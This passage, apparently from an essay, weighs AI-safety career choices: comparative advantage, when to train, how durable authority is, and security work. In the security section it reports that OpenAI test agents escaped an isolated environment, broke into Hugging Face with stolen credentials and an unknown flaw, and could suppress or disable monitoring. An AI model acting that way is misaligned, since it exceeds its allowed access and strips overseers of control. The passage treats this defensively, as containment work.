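Comparative advantage therefore changes who should do what only if jobs have diminishing returns or depend on each other, and only if people respond to one another's choices. The best arrangement for two people doesn't help one of them choose if the other won't follow it. If Dave will do outreach whatever happens, Carlie would add nothing by joining him and should do research, where her work is worth 2.

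According to 80,000 Hours, how much a group's members adjust to one another depends on whether they hear what others need, act on it, and agree about what is valuable. Friends on a small team can decide who should do what in a conversation, but strangers applying for jobs in different countries usually can't. Employers do some of this coordination for them when they decide whom to hire.

Comparative advantage also changes who should do what only when the mix of people's skills doesn't match the mix of posts. If half the posts are in research and half in operations, and half the people are best at each, everyone can follow their own strengths. If 70% are best at research, some of the extra 20% should move to operations. Even two people with identical skills may need to coordinate. Two people with Carlie's skills would produce 7 units if both took outreach and 9 if one took research instead.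 Neither has a comparative advantage over the other, so they could toss a coin to decide who moves.

One commenter on the EA Forum objected that these effects almost disappear in a large group. Two people competing for one post affect each other greatly, but an organisation with 99 operations staff would gain nearly as much from a hundredth as it did from the ninety-ninth. The commenter concluded that people who share the same goals should take the job in which they would add the most at the margin. 80,000 Hours was unsure how much comparative advantage matters in large populations.

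The objection holds when one person joins a large field. If a field's value grows with the square root of the number of people working in it, the second worker adds 59% less than the first, but the 101st adds only about 0.5% less than the 100th. The objection is weaker when only a few people study a narrow question, or when hundreds of people follow the same advice at once.

### Ada and Ben

The same reasoning applies to people who prepare for different scenarios. Suppose Ada and Ben can each do technical research for a fast scenario or policy work for a slow one. The values below are invented and already account for probability, leverage and personal fit.

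| | Research for the fast scenario | Policy for the slow scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 9 | 6 |
| Ben | 6 | 5 |

Research is the single-player advantage of both Ada and Ben. If there is room for only one researcher, Ada should take the post and Ben should do policy, because moving Ada to policy lowers the total by 3, while moving Ben lowers it by only 1. This arrangement gives a total of 14, compared with 12 if they swapped roles.

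If there is room for a second researcher, Ben's choice depends on how much of his research value he would keep after Ada had taken the best tasks. His work would be worth 6 in research and 5 in policy, so he should choose research only if he would keep more than five-sixths of his value there.

| Share of his value that Ben keeps as second researcher | Both in research | Ada in research, Ben in policy |
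|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 14 |
| Half | 12 | 14 |
| Five-sixths | 14 | 14 |
| All | 15 | 14 |

The size of the field gives a rough idea of this share. In Cotton-Barratt's first model, each doubling of effort adds the same amount. If four researchers already work on the problem and Ada becomes the fifth, Ben would add about 82% as much as he would have added in her place, so he should choose policy. If five already work on it before Ada joins, the figure rises to about 85% and he should choose research. In a field of 100 it is about 99%, and he can ignore Ada.

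He can't ignore everyone, though. Suppose 100 people like Ben are deciding whether to enter that field of 100. If each ignored the others' choices, they would all choose research, the field would double, and the last to arrive would add half as much as the first. The value of another researcher falls below five-sixths of its starting level once the field reaches 120, so only about 20 of them should choose research. The other 80 would do more good in policy, if policy work has enough room for them.

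Ada and Ben can agree on the probability of every scenario and still specialise in different ones. Their forecast affects the value of each job, while their skills and the number of useful posts affect who should take it. We can't infer from Ben's policy job that he expects AI to arrive slowly, and if he doesn't expect that, it doesn't follow that he must retrain.

A new forecast can still change the answer. Suppose the original figures were based on a 30% chance of the fast scenario and a 70% chance of the slow one, and that work aimed at one scenario is worth nothing in the other. If Ada and Ben raise the chance of the fast scenario to 40%, Ben's research becomes worth 8 and his policy work about 4.3. He should now do research if his work as the second researcher would keep more than about 54% of its value, compared with 83% before. If there is still only one research post, Ada should keep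 it and Ben should stay in policy.

### Trading places

People who disagree about what matters may also gain by coordinating. *Comparative advantage in the talent market*, a 2018 EA Forum post, gives the example of Allison and Bettina. Allison has a doctorate in machine learning and experience in policy, but thinks animal suffering matters most. Bettina has trained in economics and campaigned for farm animals, but has come to think AI matters far more. Each could find an acceptable job working on the problem she cares about most, but the post argues that both problems would get better workers if Allison worked on AI and Bettina worked on animal suffering.

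The same trade is possible between people with different timelines. Suppose Mina, a machine-learning engineer, expects a slow scenario, and Joel, a lawyer, expects a fast one. Mina can produce 4 units of research or 2 of policy work, and Joel can produce 2 units of research or 4 of policy work. Mina values a unit of policy work at 3 and a unit of research at 1, and Joel values them the other way around.

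If each works on the scenario they expect, Mina does policy and Joel does research. They produce 2 units of each, which both value at 2 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 8. If they trade places, they produce 4 units of each, which both value at 16. The trade doubles the value of their work by either person's forecast, so they can agree to it without settling whose forecast is right.

Mina and Joel might do even better by discussing their forecasts first. One commenter on the post suggested that people argue about the merits of different problems instead of trading, since many had changed their minds before. Arguing makes more sense for timelines than for values, because evidence can show that a forecast is wrong. If Mina and Joel settled on a view midway between theirs and valued each kind of work at 2, Mina's research would be worth 8 to her and her policy work 4, so she would choose research without any trade.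 Joel would choose policy for the same reason.

### Motivation and broken promises

People may do worse work on a problem they don't think is the most important. The 2018 post suggested that motivation was fairly flexible, since many people in the community had already switched problems and become interested in the new one. It also expressed doubt that weak motivation was the real obstacle, because people spent so little time trying to strengthen it.

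Mina and Joel's trade doubles the value of their work, so it would still be worthwhile unless lower motivation cut each person's productivity by more than half. Ben's margin is much smaller. If being the second researcher would reduce the value of his research by a quarter, research is worth 4.5 and policy 5, so a 10% drop in his policy output would cancel the gain from choosing policy.

A commenter on the post chose to work on biological risks because of comparative advantage, even though he thought AI was a bigger danger. He said such trades are easier between related problems, because people can feel that they are doing something very good even if it isn't the very best. He had struggled with motivation when he worked in public health, though he thought the work was valuable. His experience suggests that preparing for a scenario she thinks is unlikely would be easier for Mina than leaving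 animal welfare would be for Allison.

He also warned people against persuading themselves that a problem is more important than the evidence suggests, because the habit could damage their judgement elsewhere. Mina could safely try to enjoy research more, but she shouldn't talk herself into shorter timelines to do so. Another commenter thought avoiding this would be hardest for researchers, whose job may include judging those questions, and easier for people in operations or software. The first commenter replied that operations staff seemed to him to care about the cause just as much.

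It is also hard to make people keep their side of a trade. The table shows how much Mina would value each outcome.

| | Joel does policy | Joel does research |
|---|---|---|
| Mina does research | 16 | 6 |
| Mina does policy | 18 | 8 |

Whatever Joel does, Mina gets 2 more by doing policy, and Joel has the same incentive to do research. Both would prefer 16 to 8, but each would do better by their own values if they broke the promise while the other kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the 2018 post suggested that the community might be stuck in one, with people unwilling to work on problems that others favoured because they did not expect others to do the same for them.

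Strong disagreement makes a broken promise much worse. If Mina thought policy work was 30 times as valuable as research, the trade would still double the combined value she places on her work and Joel's, from 62 to 124. But if she did research and Joel broke his promise by doing research too, she would value the result at only 6.

A donor can stop giving as soon as the other side breaks a deal, but a worker who has spent three years learning a new field can't get those years back. One commenter noted that the danger is greatest when only one side can easily leave. If Joel learned operations skills that many employers want, while Mina became an expert in a field she thought unimportant, he could withdraw easily and she couldn't. The commenter advised people to trade only if both would find it about equally hard to withdraw. The two sides could also proceed in short stages, so that neither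 commits much before seeing what the other does.

The author suggested two other solutions. People who don't work on their favourite problem could say so publicly, which would make it easier for others to follow. Or a donor could compensate someone for switching by giving money to the problem that person leaves. Readers objected that a single donation gives the worker no reason to stay on the new problem, and that a donor who gives monthly could change their mind after the worker has switched.

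Another commenter objected to people switching without an agreement, in the hope that others would do the same. He argued that this could draw attention towards already popular problems and leave people working on what the community favoured instead of what they thought right. He would accept only explicit trades on good terms. This risk matters for Mina, because if nobody switches in return, she has moved from a job she values at 6 to one she values at 4.

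### Who is the comparison group?

80,000 Hours admitted that comparative advantage is much harder to judge than personal fit, because a person also needs to know what the other candidates would achieve in every other job they might take. It thought nobody could work out the ideal allocation of people to jobs across a whole community.

People often compare themselves with the wrong group. The 2018 post gives the example of someone whose friends all start new projects and seem better at it. This person might conclude that their advantage lies elsewhere, even if few people in the wider community can start projects. The opposite mistake is to compare oneself with the general public. Someone unusually analytical by that standard may be ordinary among applicants for AI safety research.

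The comparison group also depends on who else would fill the job. According to the 2018 post, people should usually compare themselves with others in the effective altruism community, but not when outsiders already do the work, as development economists do at the United Nations. This matters to the lawyer because many lawyers who have never thought about catastrophic AI risk might apply for a government job on AI liability.

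Suppose Ben faces a similar rival for his policy job, where he would be worth 5 and the runner-up 4. If the runner-up would otherwise practise commercial law, Ben adds only 1 by taking the job, and he should choose research if he would keep more than a sixth of his value there. But if the runner-up would otherwise do safety work worth 3.5, Ben's total effect in the policy job is 5 − 4 + 3.5 = 4.5, and he should choose research only if he would keep more than three-quarters of his value there. Ben's decision could therefore change because of what he learns about the runner-up's plans, even if he learns nothing new about himself.

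Employers have more information about comparative advantage than applicants do. *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you’re best at*, an EA Forum post about hiring at the Centre for Effective Altruism, describes people who don't apply because they are the best in the world at maintaining their company's obscure database and think they should leave the centre's jobs to others. But a charity may need a below-average graphic designer more than the world needs a brilliant database specialist. The author advised such people to apply and let the employer compare them with the other candidates. He or she had found that thinking about comparative advantage misled people more often than it helped.

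This is good advice for someone who does not know the other candidates, although an employer may give little thought to what the runner-up would do next. 80,000 Hours suggested asking about that directly, and about how much better the applicant would be than the next-best person. It also advised people to start with their single-player advantage and move away from it only as far as their evidence about others justifies. Surveys of shortages can provide some of that evidence.

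### When newcomers arrive

A person's comparative advantage can change even if the person doesn't. Ricardo saw this in his example of England trading cloth for Portugal's wine. If England discovered a much better way to make wine, the two countries might switch products, with England making all the wine and Portugal all the cloth, even though nothing had changed in Portugal's vineyards or workshops.

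One commenter on the 2018 post described the same problem in a growing community. C is 50% better than D at operations and 75% better at research. Operations staff are scarce, so C takes an operations job and D does research. Later E joins and is better than C at operations, but by then C would find it hard to move into research. The commenter thought C should have chosen research from the start.

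C is 50% better than D at operations and 75% better at research, so C's first choice of operations made sense only if D's operations work would have been worth more than 1.5 times D's research at the time. Another commenter replied that the years before E arrives also count. Suppose C adds 10 units a year in operations before E arrives and 2 a year afterwards, compared with 7 a year in research. Over a ten-year career, operations is the better choice if E takes more than about six years to arrive. If only the next three years matter, operations is better if E takes more than about two.

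People who expect short timelines can give more weight to who is available now, since newcomers have less time to change who has a comparative advantage. People preparing for a slow scenario should think more about who will join later. 80,000 Hours expected a growing community to become more like the general population, so skills that are rare everywhere should stay valuable for longer than skills rare only among current members.

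A commenter used comparative advantage to argue that someone equally suited to work on AI safety and biological risks should lean towards AI if newcomers to the community resembled university students. In 2018 the community had more than ten people with skills for AI work for each one with skills for biology, which seemed to favour choosing biology. But most universities had about as many biology students as mathematics and computer science students, so with similar newcomers, biologists would soon be easy to find. The commenter also thought the community needed five to ten times as many people working on AI as on biological risks.

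## When is it better to build skills first?

People entering AI safety have to decide when to start work. A 24-year-old with a master's degree in machine learning could become a junior safety researcher in 2027, or finish a doctorate at the end of 2031 and do better work from then on. Five years of training would make her a better fit for the job, but an extra researcher might matter most during those years.

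### The best year to aim for

Benjamin Todd said in a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that a person's ability to help rises as they gain skills and contacts, while the leverage and neglectedness of AI work fall over time. He guessed that someone who has spent ten years rising through government might help 10 to 100 times as much as a fresh graduate. He therefore thought younger people should usually aim for somewhat later scenarios, such as one in which AI research is automated in the early 2030s. Established people have less room to improve, so they can concentrate on the shortest timelines.

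A person's achievement in a year is their ability multiplied by their leverage, so the best year is the one with the largest product. Todd said the best year is where the ability and leverage curves cross, but taken literally this is wrong, because the two have different units and the crossing point depends on the scale chosen for each. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | 2027 | 2029 | 2031 | 2033 | 2035 |
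|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage | 20 | 14 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Graduate's ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Graduate's impact | 20 | 28 | 40 | 36 | 28 |
| Senior official's ability | 10 | 11 | 12 | 12.5 | 13 |
| Senior official's impact | 200 | 154 | 120 | 75 | 52 |

The graduate's curves cross in 2033, when both equal 6, but her impact is highest in 2031. Measuring leverage in units ten times as large would move the crossing to 2028, but her impact would still be highest in 2031.

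The product of ability and leverage stops rising once leverage falls by a larger percentage each year than ability grows. Todd's phrase is right if the curves show those two percentages. The official is already past that point in 2027, because her ability grows by about 5% a year while leverage falls by about 16%.

A full calculation also multiplies each of these products by the probability that the year will matter, then adds up the results for all the years a person works. In another interview that month, The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, Todd said that people should plan their careers around the years in which they could have the most impact, rather than the date AGI arrives. He said those are probably the years just before and after AGI, but there could be important work for another 10 or 15 years if AI progress is gradual. He thought everyone should plan over at least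 five to ten years.

### How soon training pays for itself

Todd also gave a quick test for training. If a year of it makes someone 20% more productive, he said, they recoup the year after roughly four or five years, so it is worth doing even on a five-year horizon. In fact it takes slightly longer. Someone who trains for the first of five years then works for four years at 1.2 times their old rate, and produces 4.8 years' worth of work instead of 5. They break even after six years, counting the year of training. The general rule is

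boost needed = years of training ÷ years of work left afterwards

| Length of training | 3-year horizon | 5-year horizon | 10-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9% | 5% | 3% |
| 1 year | 50% | 25% | 11% |
| 2 years | 200% | 67% | 25% |
| 5 years | Never pays | Never pays | 100% |

Todd's conclusion still holds in many cases after the correction, because he thought people could often gain much more than 20%. His examples were retraining in machine learning and moving into policy, which he said people can often do in a year. Short programmes look especially good, since a three-month fellowship needs to make someone only 5% more productive to make up for the time spent within five years. A doctorate needs a long time horizon or a very large increase in productivity.

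### Two years out for a master's degree

The table gives every year equal weight. Trevor Levin's *Timelines to what?*, first published on Multiplier, works through an example in which some years matter more than others. Someone could take an entry-level policy job in January 2027, or spend two years on a master's in public policy and then have 40% more impact each year until the end of 2036. After that, the degree makes no difference because the rest of their record matters more.

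If transformative AI arrived at the end of 2033 and only work done before then counted, the two options would tie exactly, because seven years of work at the ordinary rate equals five years at 1.4 times that rate. Levin preferred to weight each period by its share of the important decisions about AI, then adjust those shares for leverage. The table applies the 40% boost to both sets of weights.

| Period | Decision importance: job now | Decision importance: degree first | Adjusted for leverage: job now | Adjusted for leverage: degree first |
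|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | 15 | 0 | 44 | 0 |
| 2029–2032 | 25 | 35 | 24 | 34 |
| 2033–2036 | 20 | 28 | 19 | 27 |
| After 2036 | 40 | 40 | 13 | 13 |
| Total | 100 | 103 | 100 | 73 |

On decision importance alone, the degree is 3% better than starting work. After the adjustment for leverage it is 27% worse.

The second set of weights also raises the boost needed to break even. Someone who takes the degree gives up impact before 2029 in exchange for more impact from 2029 to 2036. On the first set of weights, the years before 2029 count for 15 and the later years for 45, so the degree has to raise the person's impact by 15 ÷ 45, or 33%. On the second set, they count for 44 and 43, so the degree has to raise it by about 100%, or roughly double it.

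The difference comes entirely from Levin's decision to triple the weight of the years before 2029. With a multiplier of 1.2 instead of 3, the break-even boost would be exactly 40%, so the degree would be worth taking if the multiplier were 1.1 but not if it were 1.3. The survey evidence behind the multiplier is far too crude to settle this, and Levin thought the arguments for more extreme ratios were about as good as those for milder ones.

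The multiplier also depends on the kind of work. Forethought favoured later dates for work to improve the future if there is no takeover. For a student who wants to do that work, the multiplier might therefore be below 1, in which case a 40% boost would be ample.

The required boost also depends on the 2036 cut-off. If the boost lasted for the rest of the person's career, it would need to be only 18% based on decision importance, and a little under 80% after adjusting for leverage. Levin pointed out that a master's degree is fairly flexible, since it is still useful if the early scenarios don't happen. He was not against all degrees, though he was on a four-year leave from his own and thought he probably wouldn't go back.

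The same method makes the graduate's doctorate harder to justify. If importance is spread evenly within each period, the years from 2027 to 2031 contain about 34% of it, or 62% after adjusting for leverage. To make up for losing those years, she would have to become about 1.5 times as productive using the first figure, or 2.6 times using the second, even if the boost were permanent. But doctoral students do research as they learn. If she produced half as much during the doctorate as she would in a job, she would need a boost of only about 25% or 80%.

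### Slow projects that pay many times more

Ord was more favourable to work that takes years to pay off. He estimated that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, including the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it and publish it, and another year or more for people to absorb it. He gave transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have had if AI posed no deadline. He had once thought it was too late to write another book, but came to believe that he had overrated this argument.

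The 80% figure depends on his forecast and on treating all later years alike. A book that starts to have an impact in 2032 keeps about 66% of its value under Levin's weights, or 38% after adjusting for leverage. Ord accepted that work on AI is more neglected now than it will be later, and that this can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. Even at 38%, the book is better if, before the discount, it would do more than 2.6 times as much good as quicker work.

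Ord thought some projects easily exceed that. In 2009 he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to effective charities. More than 10,000 people have joined, and Ord estimated that this has had thousands of times the impact he would have had by continuing to give alone. His book *The Precipice* persuaded many people to work on the largest risks to humanity. Todd similarly wrote in an EA Forum comment that people could gain roughly ten times more leverage by investing in career capital, organisations or movements. He thought many should do this with the 2030s in mind, even at some risk of being too late.

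Ord's examples are successes, but a person who starts an organisation can't know that it will succeed. Suppose a founder has a 5% chance of doing 100 times as much good as in an ordinary job, and otherwise achieves nothing. The expected value is 5 times that of the job, and 38% of that is 1.9 times the job's value, so founding the organisation is still better. If the chance of success is 2%, the same calculation gives 0.76 times the job's value, so the job is better.

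Projects that grow by compounding also need time. Giving What We Can has had 17 years to grow, and an organisation founded in 2027 would reach that age in 2044, six years after Ord's median date for transformative AI. His argument is stronger for a book or a research field that would be useful within five to ten years.

### A student's choice between sprinting and investing

A first-year university student made a bolder case for patience with a calculation that compared two options in invented units of impact. One option was to "sprint" by learning machine learning full-time and trying to contribute to alignment research as soon as possible. The other was to invest by staying at university, building foundations and perhaps helping the field to grow.

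| | Short timeline | Medium timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 5 | 2 |
| Invest | 0 | 50 |

If the two timelines are equally likely, sprinting is worth 3.5 and investing is worth 25. The student calculated that sprinting would be better only for someone at least about 91% confident in the short timeline, and thought nobody should be that confident about something this uncertain.

The method is sound, but the threshold is so high because the student assumed that investing would achieve 25 times as much as sprinting in a medium timeline. That falls within Todd's range of 10 to 100, but Todd was describing an official who had already reached an influential position after ten years. Many people who set out to reach one never do. If a fifth of them end up 25 times as useful as someone who sprints, and the rest only twice as useful, the average multiple is 6.6. Investing would then be worth about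 13 in a medium timeline, and the threshold would fall to 69%.

The other inputs also favor investing. A sprint is worth only 2 in a medium timeline, where the student expected it to leave a person without deep foundations. But someone who starts research now would also learn from several years of practice. The value of 5 for sprinting in a short timeline may be too low for anyone who thinks fast scenarios have several times the leverage of slower ones.

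| Change to the student's figures | Confidence in a short timeline at which sprinting wins |
|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| Sprinting achieves 20 in a medium timeline | 86% |
| Sprinting achieves 15 in a short timeline | 76% |
| Investing achieves 10 in a medium timeline | 62% |
| Both of the last two changes | 35% |

At 91%, almost anyone should invest, whatever they think about timelines. At 35%, reasonable forecasters would disagree. Greenblatt gives an even chance to automated AI research within five years, so on the last row he would favour sprinting. Ord gives 20% to a later milestone, so he would favour investing. The student said the figures were made up and urged readers to substitute their own.

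One reader objected that the most impressive people they had worked with were drawn to their fields and had not chosen them by optimising. If that is typical, a student who builds skills in a subject mainly because it scores well may give up before those skills become useful. Any estimate of the value of building skills should therefore account for the chance that the student will give up.

### How AI changes skills while people train

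All these calculations assume that a skill will be worth as much at the end of a course as it seemed at the start. Todd explained to 80,000 Hours how quickly that assumption can fail. Suppose an AI system can do 0.5% of a job and improves eightfold each year, which is about the fastest growth he cited for the length of tasks that AI can complete. It can do 4% of the job after one year, 32% after two, and nearly all of it after three. Someone who began a two-year course when AI could do 4% of the job would graduate when it could do almost all of it. Few whole jobs are likely to follow this pattern so neatly.

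Research at Anthropic has changed almost as fast. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that the company's AI model, Claude, led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026 and collaborated on more than 90%. Claude "leads" when it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction and a human only supervises. It was not fully autonomous in any of the work Anthropic measured. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that the share Claude led was below 1% in February.

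Anthropic estimated these shares by collecting about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouping them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. The ratings could easily be somewhat off, because Anthropic used its own model to grade its own work, but that is unlikely to account for a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months.

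The figures for code are even higher. Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, and each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), which cites the company's securities filing. Code volume is a poor measure of useful work, so engineers have not necessarily become 45 times as productive. But someone who spends two years learning to write routine code by hand is training for a task that people at Anthropic now seldom do.

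AI is getting better at choosing what to research next, as well as at writing code. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Those tests were five months apart, and the graduate's doctorate would take five years.

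Automation can also raise the value of what people still do. Todd said that engineers now feel busier because AI agents write so much code that reviewing it has become the bottleneck. He expected skills closely tied to AI development to become more valuable until AI could do nearly everything, and then to lose value. He said the skills that gain value from AI are hard to automate, complement AI, produce something people want much more of, and are hard for others to learn.

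In SuperDataScience's *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era* (2026), Todd concluded that the only durable strategy is to keep moving to whatever bottleneck AI can't yet clear. This favours working over studying, since someone in a job can see when the bottleneck changes, while a student may be committed to a syllabus for years.

Levin's example shows how much this matters. The table gives the boost the master's degree would need at graduation if its effect then grew, stayed the same or faded each year until 2036.

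| What happens to the boost after graduation | Boost needed on decision importance | Boost needed after adjusting for leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Grows by 10% a year | 24% | 71% |
| Stays the same | 33% | 100% |
| Fades by 20% a year | 61% | 184% |

A degree that initially makes someone 40% more effective is a bad choice if that boost fades by 20% a year, even if early years have no extra leverage. If the boost grows, the degree is a good choice based on decision importance alone, but it falls well short after adjusting for leverage.

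### Competence may be enough

AI tools also affect how much training people need. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 in which people used Claude Code, the company's programming tool. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached a verified success, such as a program that passed its tests, 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other occupations, so a background in coding helped only a little.

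Knowledge of the subject mattered more. Novices at the task had verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people rated intermediate or better. Most of the benefit came from working knowledge, and deep expertise added little. A lawyer who wants a program that finds missing clauses in contracts needs to know which clauses should be there, but may not need to know how to write the program.

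This suggests that the first months of learning a new field are the most valuable, and that many people could now stop studying sooner. But the evidence is limited, because Claude judged both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript, so someone might have scored well on both just by writing confidently. The researchers also couldn't see whether anyone used the results. The sessions were mostly practical tasks, so they don't show that a working knowledge is enough for original safety research, where a few people may produce most of the value.

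### Do authority and trust last longer?

Career capital such as legal authority, trust and institutional position will probably lose value more slowly than drafting or programming skills, because it depends on more than being able to do a task. A judge can issue a binding ruling because she holds the office, and an AI system that drafts a better ruling still can't issue it. However good their tools, newcomers will also find it hard to quickly build the trust that officials have after working together for ten years.

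The evidence for this is mostly indirect. In January 2026, Anthropic took various job descriptions, removed the tasks that people already use Claude for, and looked at what was left. Property managers would lose bookkeeping and keep contract negotiations and stakeholder dealings, which rely on trust. But travel agents would lose complex planning and keep routine ticket purchases and payments. So automation does not always leave people with the work that needs the most judgement, though this exercise did not observe what employers did.

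Todd described an economic model that gives some theoretical support. It comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI trends. In the model, human wages rise about tenfold and later crash if AI eventually does every task, but they keep rising indefinitely if 1% of tasks always stay with people. Todd thought the remaining 1% might include tasks that society doesn't allow AI to do, or tasks where people want a human to be responsible. The model is hypothetical, and it concerns wages, which are a poor guide to how much someone reduces the risk of catastrophe.

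There is also evidence that people give up important decisions willingly. More than half of roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude involved people delegating consequential tasks, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026). An official could keep the power to sign a rule while AI systems decided its contents. Her position would still matter if she were able and willing to reject the rule, but much less if she signed whatever she received.

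None of these studies measured how quickly authority or trust loses value, so any number for it is a guess, but a guess can still show how much the difference matters. Suppose half of the lawyer's advantage comes from drafting skill, which loses 30% of its value each year, and half from legislators' trust in her, which keeps its value. After four years she would have 62% of her original advantage, compared with 24% if all of it had come from drafting. She could therefore gain more from a year working with a legislative committee than from a year improving her drafting.

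People can also lose positions of influence for reasons unrelated to automation. A political appointee in Washington may lose her post when the next president takes office in January 2029, and an adviser trusted by one minister may have little influence with the next. Authority over AI companies is useful only while those companies still have to obey it, which is least certain in a fast scenario.

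## What do policy, law and security careers offer in each scenario?

Security is the easiest of these careers to fit to an uncertain timeline, because the work can take effect without new legislation. An engineer who deletes an old password from a hospital's network makes the hospital harder to attack the same day. Lawyers and policy staff can change what whole companies do, but this usually takes longer and depends on the companies complying.

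### Defending ordinary institutions

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used software that security professionals had designed for testing networks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). With this software, an AI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with little human direction) searches a network exhaustively, learns immediately from its failures and costs little to run. The NCSC found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and it thought good practice would prevent nearly all the attacks. But careless organisations now have less time to correct their mistakes, because an attacker can find a forgotten key within minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years.

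The FBI issued a similar warning on 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), in which "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI. It describes campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement. These attacks combine several small weaknesses, so the FBI advised defenders to first fix those on a route to something important. Suppose a hospital has 200 minor weaknesses, and three of them together lead from the page where visitors book parking to the patients' records. Fixing any one of the three closes that route, whereas fixing 20 of the 200 at random would leave it open about 73% of the time.

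How much damage the attacks have done is less clear. According to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026), the FBI did not name the targeted agencies or announce any arrests. The American agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity said only that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. Most attacks on hospitals harm patients without threatening civilisation, so someone whose main aim is to prevent human extinction may see fairly low leverage in this work. Attacks on electricity or water supplies could do far more harm. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns that Britain will face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

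Misuse of this kind has already begun, so the security engineer can justify defending hospitals even if timelines are short. His work would protect patients in 2027 whether or not AI companies automated their research in 2028.

### What the engineer could take to an AI company

Much of the same work applies to loss of control. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the AI used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. Human attackers use both methods too. The table lists four of the FBI's recommendations and adds how an AI company could use each to contain its own agents.

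| Recommendation | Against criminals with AI tools | Against a company's own AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Give software short-lived credentials that work for one task | A stolen credential soon stops working | An agent that finds a credential can do little with it |
| Revoke access and isolate machines automatically | The response keeps up with an attack that moves faster than staff can | The system cuts off an escaping agent before it reaches other machines |
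| Stop AI tools that read outside text from making payments or changing settings | A fake invoice can't trigger a payment | An agent can't make such a tool change settings by sending it a message |
| Test the network automatically | Staff find weak routes before criminals do | Staff find gaps in the isolated environment before an experiment starts |

The engineer's knowledge of medical devices and health regulations would be of little use at an AI company. He would also face a harder kind of intruder. A criminal has to get into a hospital's network and rarely helps maintain its security monitoring, while an AI company's own agents start inside the network and may be writing parts of its software. According to Boone, California's attorney general noted in his complaint that OpenAI had found agents inside the company that could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off.

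### Finding flaws and guarding models

AI has also changed how people find and fix software flaws. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that big technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers, fixed more than a thousand in one month. When the NCSC published its annual report on 3 November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting such flaws. The agency's warning three weeks later is consistent with this, because it concerned familiar weaknesses such as exposed keys, which software updates don't fix.

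If AI keeps finding flaws this quickly, people who can get the fixes installed will be scarcer than people who can find the flaws. Suppose a hospital can safely install only 50 updates a month because it can't keep switching off its scanners, but its suppliers release 200. An engineer could make the hospital safer by working out which 50 updates to install first, or by redesigning the network so that the other 150 matter less, but not by finding another hundred flaws.

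In April 2026 Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start through Project Glasswing. It withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones, and gave it to selected organisations to secure their own software. Epoch AI (2026) concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The head start lasted about two months, which is too short for anyone to retrain, so only people who already worked at the selected organisations, or could join them at once, could make use of it.

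Another job is protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Protecting weights would do little against the attacks that the NCSC described, which it attributed partly to cheap, capable models that anyone can download and to illegal resellers of access. It matters for stronger models whose weights companies don't release. If such a model could automate AI research, a thief could use it for that as well as for hacking, so the job has the most leverage in a fast scenario. In a slow one, each successful defence keeps a model from criminals only until freely available models match it.

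### How much one more defender adds

ISC2 (2024), a membership body for security workers, estimated in its *Cybersecurity Workforce Study* that about 5.5 million people worldwide worked in security. Far fewer also understand how AI companies train, test and run their most capable models. Nobody has a reliable count, so suppose there are 500.

In Cotton-Barratt's first model, one extra person adds less in a larger field. Even if doubling the whole profession would do 1,000 times as much good as doubling the specialist group of 500, one extra person would do about 11 times as much good in the specialist group. But if one security worker in a thousand learned the necessary AI skills, 5,500 people would join the 500, and this advantage would disappear. That could easily happen over a decade. In a fast scenario there may not be time, which is a reason for the security engineer to move early if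 he moves at all.

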